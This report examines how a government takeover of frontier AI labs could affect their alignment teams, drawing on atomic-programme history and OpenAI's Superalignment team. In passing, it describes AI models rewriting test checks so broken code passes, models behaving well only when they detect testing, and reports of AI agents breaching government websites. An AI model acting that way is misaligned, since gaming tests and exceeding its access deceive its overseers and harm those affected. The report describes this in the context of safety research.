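# Government takeover of frontier AI labs and the continuity of their alignment teams

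## What a government takeover could mean for an alignment team

A government can take over an AI company by seizing it, merging it with its rivals into a single project, or directing what it does while the owners keep it. Governments have reasons to consider all three, because the most capable AI systems now matter for cyber defence, weapons and large parts of the economy. A small share of each company's staff works on making those systems safe, and how a takeover would affect that work is an open question. No Western government had taken over one of the leading companies by early December 2026, so the evidence comes from partial cases, older history and written proposals.

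### Frontier labs and their alignment teams

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Examples include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, and most lists add Elon Musk's xAI. The company first trains a model to predict text from an enormous collection, then adjusts it by rewarding the behaviour it wants. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings rather than from rules engineers can read, and a model that does well in testing may have learned something slightly different from what its developers intended.

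Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. A lab's alignment team is the staff whose main job is this research or closely related safety work.

Much of an alignment team's work is building tests that give a model a chance to cheat. A researcher might give a model a programming task along with a file of automatic checks that it can edit. The model can fix the program, or it can rewrite the checks so that a broken program passes. The researcher runs the task thousands of times, counts the cheating, reads the model's written reasoning, asks the training staff to change the rewards, and runs everything again. Other team members record a model's internal numerical activity while it answers and look for patterns that appear when it has recognized that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when such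 a pattern is present, its test results are poor evidence of how it will behave in real use. Others monitor the lab's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with access to computers. Agent failures have already come up in politics. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) describes a TIME interviewer asking the president about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal government websites.

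Most of this work needs the newest model. A team can't study multi-step deception in a model too weak to plan it. Measurements of one model's internal activity do not carry over neatly to its successor, so the team has to rebuild its measurement tools each time. The team also needs access before training ends, because a model is easiest to change during training. All of this uses the same scarce chips that the company needs for its products and its next model, so people inside labs constantly argue over computing power.

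### Seizure, merger and direction

The word "nationalization" brings to mind seizure, in which the state becomes a lab's owner. A merger goes further and combines several labs into a single state-led national project that replaces competing domestic companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted something like this in 2024, when he forecast a Manhattan Project for AI. Under direction, ownership doesn't change, but the state uses contracts, orders, licences or threats to decide what a private lab may build, whom it may employ or whom it may serve.

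Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in 2024 that Aschenbrenner's picture was the wrong default. They expected "soft nationalization," in which state control grows through contracts, orders, stakes and rules, without a transfer of ownership. They listed thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from ordinary regulation to something close to direct government control. Some concern management, such as government oversight of a lab's daily operations. Others limit large training runs, computing power, customers or uses. The security levers cover classified research and personnel, and the strongest would require key researchers to work for the government. The financial levers include shareholdings. Cheng and Katzke thought the government would combine levers as its security worries grew, and would turn to total nationalization only as a last resort.

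Their reasons were mostly practical. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI labs were closely integrated with the rest of their businesses. Buying them out, or buying Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, looked financially implausible, and owners and shareholders would fight a buyout in court and in Congress. American policymakers had also spent decades moving industries toward private ownership.

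An early objection was that these reasons apply only to an ordinary industry. If a government came to believe that AI would decide the fate of the country, it would find the money and the legal theory to nationalize the labs or do something indistinguishable from it. Cheng and Katzke replied that politics moves slowly, so the government would spend some years trying less drastic measures first. They also questioned what ownership would add for a state that already had the kinds of control it wanted. Events so far fit their account. Stan reports that Trump told TIME he would not nationalize the labs. Yet according to Axios (2026), his administration has used sweeping export controls against Anthropic and the Pentagon has designated the company a supply-chain risk, both without the government owning a share of it. These events do not settle the objection, which is about a government far more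 alarmed than this one has been.

The government also needs much less legal authority to direct a lab than to take it over. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay owners for property it takes. Under export-control law, however, the Commerce Department can already restrict who receives a technology, and the "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it. Through procurement, a supply-chain-risk designation can keep a company's products out of defence work.

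### The five conditions for continuity

An alignment team can formally survive a government takeover and still be unable to do its job. It needs five things to keep working, and it can lose any one of them without losing the others.

- It needs its people. A rule that admitted only staff with a security clearance, the official permission to see classified information that follows a background investigation, could send many researchers home while the models, the research plan, the team's authority and its outside contacts stayed as they were.
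- It needs access to models and computing power. Anthropic disabled two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users in June 2026 after an order from Trump in a dispute over foreign access, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat* (2026); an outside researcher who relied on those models would have kept a job, an agenda and colleagues, and lost the thing under study.
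- It needs control of its agenda. Officials could keep the whole team, give it more chips than before, and assign it to testing whether models help enemies build weapons, so that nobody had time left for whether the models deceive their own developers.
- It needs authority to object or to stop work. A ministry could read every warning the team writes and release the model anyway, or impose compelled retraining, a state order that a lab change a model's trained behaviour, for example by removing its refusals.
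- It needs contact with outside researchers. If the state classified the project, the team could go on with the same staff and the same experiments, but nobody outside could check its results or tell it that another group had already found the error.

The form of takeover does not determine which condition fails. A government order can cause a private company to lose staff within a day. A state-owned project could in principle protect all five conditions, and advocates of a single project claim that it would also increase the safety margin, which is the time and computing power a developer can spend on safety without losing its lead.

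### Stakes, shares and the argument of 2026

Most of the public argument in 2026 was about ownership. On 5 June Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he described as making the public a partner. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats the remark as a convergence between the president and the left. Four people familiar with the matter told the Washington Examiner that the talk surprised some of the companies (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a plan in which each leading AI company would give the government 5 percent of its equity. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake. Asked again on 28 September,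 Trump told TIME "I might", and by early December the government had announced no stake in any of the three companies.

The Trump administration held stakes in many other companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, put the number at 40 on 19 November. Soon afterwards, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported a count of 41 by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that the administration had built this portfolio without approval from Congress, whereas Congress had approved the bank rescues of 2008.

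The terms of the largest stake do not look like a bid for control, which is how Klaassen describes the stakes. The Commerce Department's agreement with the chipmaker Intel covers 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, about a tenth of the company. According to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026), the government got no board seat and no rights to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Roughly a third of the shares were still in escrow, pending milestones in a Pentagon chip programme. A stake on those terms in a frontier lab would not directly affect any of the five conditions.

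But the government's control may come from somewhere other than its shares. Trump announced the Intel deal days after calling on the company's chief executive to resign, and that pressure came from the presidency. The government owned no part of Nvidia when, in November 2026, the company's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) attributes the reversal to alleged heavy lobbying by the White House. A government with that much influence over who runs a company could presumably have a say in who runs its safety research. A contract can also attach large powers to a small holding. In U.S. Steel the government holds a "golden share", which CBS News describes as a right to veto some corporate decisions. A golden share in an AI lab that covered the release of new models would give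 the state some of the authority to stop work, the fourth condition, which it could use to back the alignment team or to overrule it.

Even a silent shareholder benefits when a company's value rises. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion, and concludes that the government would have a financial incentive to help such companies grow. A safety team that advised holding back a profitable model would then be advising against the Treasury's financial interest as well as its employer's. DeHaven raises a similar worry, comparing the government to a referee, who should not own part of a team.

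Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further than Trump. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. He estimates the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion. The bill would give the shares to a seven-member commission, which would vote them "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the bill summary in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also calls for equal representation on each company's board.

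This would let the government direct the labs as well as own a stake in them, which could help or hurt an alignment team. Internal objectors would gain a powerful ally if the commission took safety seriously. But a commission under pressure to keep paying its promised annual dividend of more than $1,000 to every American would have a reason to want growth. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. Democrats have since won control of Congress in the November midterms, though a president who opposes regulating the industry would still have to sign it.

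Kalash (2026) takes a middle position in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* He thinks that nationalization has already begun, through stakes, procurement, export controls and security vetoes. He would accept a small public stake if it were held by a ring-fenced fund, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, with voting rights capped or suspended and no special power over model outputs. Safety rules would come from general law and independent regulators. Where public money supports a lab, he thinks the state should negotiate escrow for its safety documentation, so that the records survive if the company fails. Escrow would not preserve the team, however, and its knowledge of a particular model is mostly unwritten.

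In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 8 June 2026), Adam Thierer rejects public stakes of any size. He separates "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, from "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing. His "soft" is narrower than Cheng and Katzke's, which includes orders and contracts. He argues that both kinds end with officials deciding which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed, and he would rather address the risks with broad taxes and generally applicable rules. His concern is competition and innovation, but his point about technical solutions also applies to safety research, because a single owner may settle on one alignment method while competing labs can pursue different ones.

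The journalist Spencer Ackerman made the opposite case on 30 October. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. People outside the labs, he writes, can't tell whether those inside are building an extinction machine or committing routine fraud. He attacks a draft bill, promoted by Anthropic, that by his account would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. He also criticizes safety-minded employees who stay at the labs. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Ackerman calls it nihilism for such people to keep building it. A government that took over the labs for Ackerman's reasons might not consider their alignment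 teams worth preserving.

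## Scientists and safety researchers in the American atomic programme, 1942–1975

The United States government has taken full control of a dangerous new technology once before. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from 1942 to the end of 1946, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, then ran the atomic programme until January 1975. Some proposals for a national AI project take the Manhattan Project as their model. What happened to the programme's experts when they objected is also unusually well documented, because many of the letters, hearing transcripts and official histories are now public.

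In 1944 and 1945 some physicists objected to the government's plans for the bomb. In the early 1970s, engineers whom the Atomic Energy Commission paid to study reactor accidents came to doubt that the safety systems in new nuclear power stations would work. The engineers are the closer equivalent of an alignment team, because their job was to find out whether a powerful machine would stay under control.

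### The bomb scientists' objections

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, followed his British mentor, James Chadwick, to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, in 1944. He believed that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. That March General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, dined at the Chadwicks' house. By Rotblat's account, Groves said that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat calls the remark "a disagreeable shock" in *Rotblat Account*, and the Nuclear Museum counts it among the main reasons he left. He stayed at first because the Germans might still find a shortcut, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up on a bomb long before, and he resigned.

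Rotblat's departure alarmed the security staff. Officials showed Chadwick a thick dossier that, in Rotblat's words, boiled down to his being a spy. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) quotes the passage and adds that his belongings disappeared on the train journey home. American authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, according to the Digital Commonwealth summary of an interview with him, so his colleagues did not learn why he had left. Pugwash History describes him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds, and the CERN Courier finds it remarkable how few people at Los Alamos questioned the work once Germany was close to defeat. Nearly everyone there may have agreed with the project, but the order to keep quiet makes their silence weaker evidence of agreement, since anyone else with doubts could easily have thought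 he was alone.

Scientists argued more openly at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Its head, Arthur Compton, was one of four physicists on the Scientific Panel, which advised the Interim Committee. The committee's officials, under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, handled policy on the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the panel was created partly to appease discontented scientists on the project. Compton briefed his staff on the committee's findings on 2 June 1945, and a flurry of activity followed, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Nine days later seven of the scientists, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that only international control of atomic power could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would set one off. They thought a treaty would also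 need inspections and other controls, since no country could stake its existence on trusting the others (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Franck took the report to Washington, where one of Stimson's aides told him, untruthfully, that the secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a cover note that criticized the report for ignoring the lives the bomb would probably save. The Nuclear Museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. The Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and on 16 June the Scientific Panel told the committee that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) also recommends telling Russia, France and China about the work before the attack, which takes up part of the Chicago scientists' argument. On 21 June the committee reaffirmed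 its recommendation.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then petitioned Truman directly over the use of the bomb against Japan, with 69 co-signers at the Chicago laboratory (*Szilard petition, July 17, 1945*). Gest, who was a signer at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, recalls meetings there as well in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an Army officer under Groves. Nichols gave it to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves had already begun to look for a way to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces his letter to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser and Szilard's former employer, asking about a meeting.

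Delivering the petition sooner probably would not have changed the decision to use the bomb. The president's advisers had considered the alternatives, and four eminent physicists had told them what most of the government already believed. Groves could also argue that elected leaders and their cabinet should decide how to fight a war, and that the Chicago scientists knew little about the fighting in the Pacific. But none of this required him to hold back a petition addressed to the president. Scientists were allowed to send dissenting opinions only through the officers whose plans they were criticizing, and those officers could stop them without replying.

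The project's scientists kept their jobs, laboratories and materials throughout the war, so the first two conditions for continuity held. They had no independent authority to object, and their superiors chose which objections to pass on. Secrecy cut them off from outside researchers and, in Rotblat's case, from his own colleagues. Groves and his superiors set the agenda, though few at Los Alamos seem to have minded until the war ended.

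### Los Alamos after the war

Los Alamos lost most of its staff after the war. According to the Nuclear Museum, nearly two in three employees left. *Los Alamos Science* (1983) gives a staff of 1,200 for 1946, and together the two figures would imply a wartime staff of more than 3,000. J. Robert Oppenheimer resigned as director in October 1945. The eight wartime division leaders, among them Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, began leaving on 1 November and had all gone by 8 February 1946, according to *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official account written in 1946 and 1947.

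Few people left Los Alamos in protest. Truslow and Smith describe professors whose universities wanted them back for the new academic year, graduate students who had interrupted their degrees, and about 1,600 enlisted men who wanted to leave the military. *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, also mentions the large salaries that universities were offering to rebuild their departments. Housing was poor, and resentment of the Army's management peaked during a severe water shortage in the winter of 1945–46. There was also no agreement on what the laboratory was for. One senior scientist thought it should become a monument, others wanted it to do only peaceful research, and others thought it had to go on making weapons.

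Norris Bradbury, the new director, took the last view and planned for a staff about a third of its wartime size. At first, people who could not decide stayed on, waiting for a better offer, and morale suffered. In May 1946 the laboratory announced that from 1 September it would no longer pay the journey home of staff who left, apart from special cases, which forced the undecided to choose. Truslow and Smith remark that those who stayed had thereby committed themselves to the laboratory's success. The policy roughly sorted the staff by their attitude to weapons work, and nobody had to dismiss a dissenter. Some of those who left had strong convictions against further classified work. A larger number returned occasionally as consultants, so the laboratory kept some of their knowledge.

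The Army reorganized safety work in the same months. In August 1945 a consulting engineer recommended that one officer take charge of accident prevention for both the military post and the laboratory. Groves's staff adopted the idea, and in January 1946 the laboratory lost its own safety engineer post. Several divisions, including the one that handled plutonium chemistry, kept active safety programmes, but in others the safety committees lost interest and began to fall apart. In December 1946 the laboratory again appointed its own safety engineer.

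Two men died in this period from experiments that brought nuclear material close to a chain reaction. Harry Daghlian received his fatal dose in August 1945 and Louis Slotin in May 1946. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand only after Slotin's accident, although Bradbury had directed staff to stop any practice known to be unsafe, whatever its priority. The days of work lost to injuries per thousand hours rose from 2.49 in 1945 to 8.23 in 1946, while the number of injuries per hour worked hardly changed. Truslow and Smith do not blame the reorganization for the rise, and a few serious accidents can change such a figure greatly.

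The Atomic Energy Commission, a panel of five civilians that Congress had set up the year before, took over the atomic programme on 1 January 1947. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes its control of the technology as a virtual government monopoly. Bradbury wrote to the new commissioners in November 1946 to explain what the laboratory could do. He assumed that the country would need atomic weapons research for an unknown time to come, and wrote that the laboratory did not presume to tell the commission what national policy should be. He reported that the civilian staff still continually feared that the Army would "take over", and that the laboratory had declassified about two hundred scientific documents, which let its researchers back into the wider scientific world. The handover therefore restored some outside contact, but by then the laboratory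 had lost most of its people and had largely stopped arguing about its agenda.

### The removal of Oppenheimer's clearance

After he left Los Alamos, Oppenheimer continued to advise the government as chairman of the commission's General Advisory Committee. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the work to proceed a few months later. In December 1953 the commission, now under Lewis Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Nichols, who had handled the Szilard petition, was by then the commission's general manager and signed the letter of charges. The letter cited both Oppenheimer's Communist associations before and during the war and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

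A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

The commission's defenders had a real argument, since Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, and a lesser figure might have lost his clearance for that. In their opinion, the majority of commissioners cited his character and associations and disclaimed any reliance on his advice about the bomb. But the timing fits that explanation badly, because the government had known about the lie for a decade. If it wanted only to keep secrets from him, it could have stopped consulting him and let the contract lapse. In December 2022 the Energy Department,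 the commission's distant successor, vacated the decision and called the process flawed.

After losing his clearance, Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and could still write and lecture, but he could no longer read the documents on which any serious criticism of weapons policy depended. He had lost access, the second condition, and with it the authority to object. An agency can revoke an adviser's clearance without proving a crime or answering the adviser's argument, after a hearing that it runs itself. The agency in charge of any AI project that required clearances would have the same power. A cleared alignment researcher who opposed the release of a model could lose the right to see the test results and would then have to argue from memory.

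### What the reactor researchers doubted

In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors. It left the Atomic Energy Commission to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency, because the commission put its military and promotional work first. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby feared that unnecessary regulation would kill the industry at birth. The next year the commission granted a building permit for an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie despite the reservations of its outside safety panel.

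By 1970 utilities were ordering reactors that produced about a billion watts each. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), the online copy of an account written soon after the events and sympathetic to the critics, describes how one could fail. The core held about a hundred tons of uranium, in pellets inside tens of thousands of thin metal fuel rods. High-pressure water flowed between the rods and carried off the heat, keeping the metal at about 600°F while the centres of the pellets reached about 4,000°F. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, because it depended on the water, but the radioactive products in the fuel would still give off enough heat to melt it. An emergency core cooling system had to flood the core with fresh water within a minute or so. Otherwise the core would start to melt within minutes, and within an hour it could melt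 through the six-inch steel of the reactor vessel.

No one had tested an emergency cooling system on a full-sized reactor. Engineers had designed these systems almost entirely from simplified computer calculations, and in November and December 1970 researchers at the Atomic Energy Commission's test station in Idaho checked the calculations on a small model. The programs predicted that the emergency water would cool the core, but in the tests the escaping steam swept the water out through the break in the pipe. The tests showed that the programs were wrong about the model, and the case for the real systems rested on similar programs. However, the model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail.

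Researchers at Oak Ridge, by then one of the commission's national laboratories, heated fuel rods and saw them swell, buckle and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit that the commission was about to allow. Swollen rods narrow the channels that emergency cooling water must flow through. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later used the Oak Ridge data to estimate that about 85 percent of the rods in a core might cause blockages of 70 to 100 percent. An Oak Ridge manager confirmed that Kendall had used the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy.

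The commission had to decide whether to keep licensing reactors while these questions were open, and each month of delay cost the utilities millions of dollars. It set up a task force, and on 1 June 1971 Morris Rosen, who headed the commission's branch that evaluated such systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, wrote to it that the computer programs could not provide a clear basis for licensing. On 29 June the commission adopted interim rules that every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet. That month it also cancelled funding for the Oak Ridge fuel-rod experiments. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research there, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after such an accident.

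### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

Outsiders made the doubts public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at MIT, had intervened against the licence for a reactor near Boston. In November 1971 Kendall, the physicist James MacKenzie and the economist Daniel Ford visited Oak Ridge and were surprised that the scientists there largely agreed with them. Similar challenges spread to other licensing cases, and the commission decided to settle the issue in one national hearing, which opened in January 1972. The hearing took 135 days, spread over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

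The commission appointed the hearing board and would make the final decision itself. It refused to let the environmental groups subpoena witnesses or documents, and it withheld its safety panel's review of the interim rules. Under threat of a lawsuit, it did release many internal memoranda, including the one from Rosen and Colmar. Both men testified in person. Rosen said the commission was disregarding the advice of what was probably a majority of its knowledgeable staff, and Colmar called the rules "a triumph of hope over reason".

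The groups' lawyer, Myron Cherry, asked whether any member of the task force could not personally support its testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that systems that passed the rules might fail to prevent a meltdown if one variable in the programs were 20 percent lower, a difference that other witnesses put within the uncertainty of measurement. Stephen Hanauer, the task force's chairman, disagreed, but conceded under questioning that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

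P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose fuel-rod work the commission had ended, gave bland written testimony and then criticized the rules sharply in person. When the lawyer challenged him to show that others shared his view, he read a list of 28 colleagues into the record.

Such candour was partly official policy. James Schlesinger, the commission's chairman since 1971, telephoned Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, and asked him to make sure his people presented their views "fully and without reservation". Weinberg passed on the message, but wrote back that the commission should have involved its laboratories when it prepared the rules, rather than afterwards when it prepared the testimony. Lower down, however, commission staff discouraged candour. Someone on the legal staff accidentally gave Ford a sheet of advice for witnesses that included the instruction "Never disagree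 with established policy."

### Budgets, reports and jobs

Much of the pressure came from the commission's reactor development division, run by Milton Shaw. Its main project was the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. Shaw also controlled all the commission's research on reactor safety. The *Science* reporter Robert Gillette found that between 1965 and 1968 the commission spent elsewhere, or left unspent, $12 million, about 8.5 percent of the money Congress had voted for reactor safety. Some of the rest went to research on the safety of future breeders.

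Shaw's office reviewed the laboratories' reports before publication. J. Curtis Haire, who managed nuclear safety work for Aerojet Nuclear, the company that ran the Idaho research, testified that his staff had been forced to remove nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. When Cherry called this "censoring" the next day, Shaw accepted the word. He defended the practice by saying that reports by people working for him should contain facts, not speculation. A funder can reasonably ask for that, and applying results from the small Idaho model to real reactors did involve speculation. But Haire thought the office mainly wanted to avoid questions from the public, and said Shaw's deputy had essentially told him so.

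Several of the critics lost their positions. The commission moved Rosen to an advisory post in early January 1972, just before the hearings opened, and he later left. He said he had to regard the move as a promotion. Colmar asked for a transfer. After Haire testified, his company took him off safety work and put him in charge of "program development", but denied that this was a reprisal. Aerojet's president had warned that an employee whose comments damaged relations with the commission might not keep the same job. Shaw insisted on a similar rule at Oak Ridge, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, and Weinberg could protect staff only by moving them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not fund.

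Union Carbide, which operated Oak Ridge under contract, told Weinberg in 1972 that it was firing him. He took a year's leave and formally resigned in December 1973. The National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2008) puts his growing concern about reactor safety at the centre of his conflict with the commission. Weinberg himself said in an interview with Oak Ridge National Laboratory that Shaw was single-mindedly committed to the breeder reactor planned for Clinch River in Tennessee, while Weinberg favoured a reactor that used molten salt and thorium because he thought it safer. Both accounts involve safety, but Oak Ridge had developed the molten-salt reactor, so Weinberg was also defending his own laboratory's project. His case is therefore less clearly a punishment for safety warnings than Rosen's or Haire's.

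All five conditions came under attack in this case, and only the researchers' contact with outsiders survived. They lost people, experiments and control of their agenda, and the commission overrode their written objections. The contact continued because the civilian reactor programme had been unclassified for many years, so Kendall and Ford could read the reports and visit the laboratories. Anonymous employees also posted documents to Cherry in unmarked envelopes.

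### Separating the regulator from the promoter

In the short run the critics won little. In autumn 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the commission told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with licences for seventeen new plants. Kendall concluded that the commission had used the national hearing mainly to remove the question from local hearings. The final rules of December 1973 were slightly stricter than the interim ones, and the commission's staff thought some reactors might have to run up to 20 percent below full power until their owners upgraded them. Kendall called the rule changes largely cosmetic.

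The organization of the work changed more. Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, replaced Schlesinger as chairman in early 1973. In May she took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw and gave it to Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the outside safety panel. Shaw resigned a few weeks later at her demand. The trade press reported that safety researchers in Idaho were "dancing in the streets". Ray's appointment probably did more to bring about the change than more than a year of testimony, since Schlesinger had backed Shaw when a Tennessee senator proposed the same change in 1972.

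Congress went further in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974, which abolished the commission. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued licences and enforced safety rules, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons, reactor development and the national laboratories. The law also gave the regulator a research office, which could fund experiments without asking the people who promoted reactors. Most of the researchers still worked in laboratories that belonged to the other agency, so they were not independent. Congress did not give legal protection to nuclear workers who reported safety problems until 1978.

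The new arrangement did not prevent accidents. In March 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, without a major release of dangerous radiation, according to the NRC's own history. The emergency cooling had started, but the operators, misled by their instruments, cut it back. Larger tests in Idaho around the same time found that fuel stayed cooler than the rules assumed, and in 1988 the regulator allowed more realistic and less demanding calculations. So the commission may have been right that most of its reactors were safe enough. But the researchers complained that nobody knew this in 1971, and that the commission had cut off the experiments that could have shown it.

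### How far the comparison holds

The wartime project is a poor model for alignment research in several ways. Los Alamos had a clear goal, and although its staff had to invent much of the design, they knew from the physics what success would look like. The test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 showed at once that the bomb worked. An alignment team has no such test, since a model may behave well only because it has recognized that it is being tested. The success of the Manhattan Project is therefore weak evidence on whether a crash programme could solve alignment. The physicists also had an enemy whose defeat would end the emergency, and for many of them it did. A government that took over the labs because of competition with China could not say when the competition would be over.

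Most of the physicists had nowhere else to do this work during the war. After the war, other employers competed for them, and Los Alamos shrank by about two-thirds in little more than a year. Alignment researchers already have rival employers, so a takeover might look more like Los Alamos in late 1945 than in 1944. But they would give up more by leaving. Fermi could return to a university and do first-rate physics there, whereas a researcher who left a merged national AI project would lose access to the newest models, and no other domestic lab would have models as capable.

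The reactor safety researchers are a closer parallel to alignment teams. They studied failures that had not yet happened, in machines that their funders wanted to build quickly, and a single office decided which of their experiments to fund. A government that held shares in the labs, bought their models and also judged whether those models were safe would face the same conflict of interest that Congress ended in 1974. It would also have less time to notice the problem. Reactor designs last for decades, so a hearing that took a year and a half could still affect most of the reactors at issue. An AI lab may replace its leading model several times in a year and a half.

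Secrecy would make an even larger difference. The Westinghouse lawyer asked Kendall and Ford whether anyone knew more about emergency cooling than they did. Kendall answered that many of the engineers did, but that he and Ford were free to speak. They could do so because they had read the engineers' reports, which outsiders would not be able to read in a classified AI project.

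## How private labs have kept and lost alignment teams

The atomic programme's record would be a weak argument against a government takeover if private labs treated their safety researchers no better. Alignment teams at private labs have broken up several times without government involvement. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, many of whose former staff have talked to reporters or posted in public. This makes OpenAI easier to criticize than its rivals, whose records are harder to judge.

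### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had run the company's earlier alignment team. Most of the earlier team joined the new one, according to a tweet by Leike in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" over the four years. Some of the planned work would need a lot of computing power, such as deliberately training misaligned models to check that the team's methods caught them.

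In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that amount, according to six people familiar with its work. Executives set the team's share in a quarterly budget, far below the pledge. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused this team's requests. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, but Leike had already written publicly, after resigning, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

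The pledge was also vague. Split evenly over four years, it came to 5 percent a year of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and a shrinking share of its total as the company bought more chips. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure, so OpenAI could have given the team 1 or 2 percent for three years and promised the rest for the fourth.

The team still published some research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine smarter than they are. The researchers trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 did far better than the weaker model on language tasks. Outsiders could not have run this experiment, because they could not train GPT-4. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of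 chips held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever had lost his influence by then. As a member of OpenAI's board, he voted in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources called him the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Five of them thought the team's access to chips got worse after the board dispute, while another said the team had been short of them from the start. Either way, its access depended on the goodwill of executives who could change the allocation every three months.

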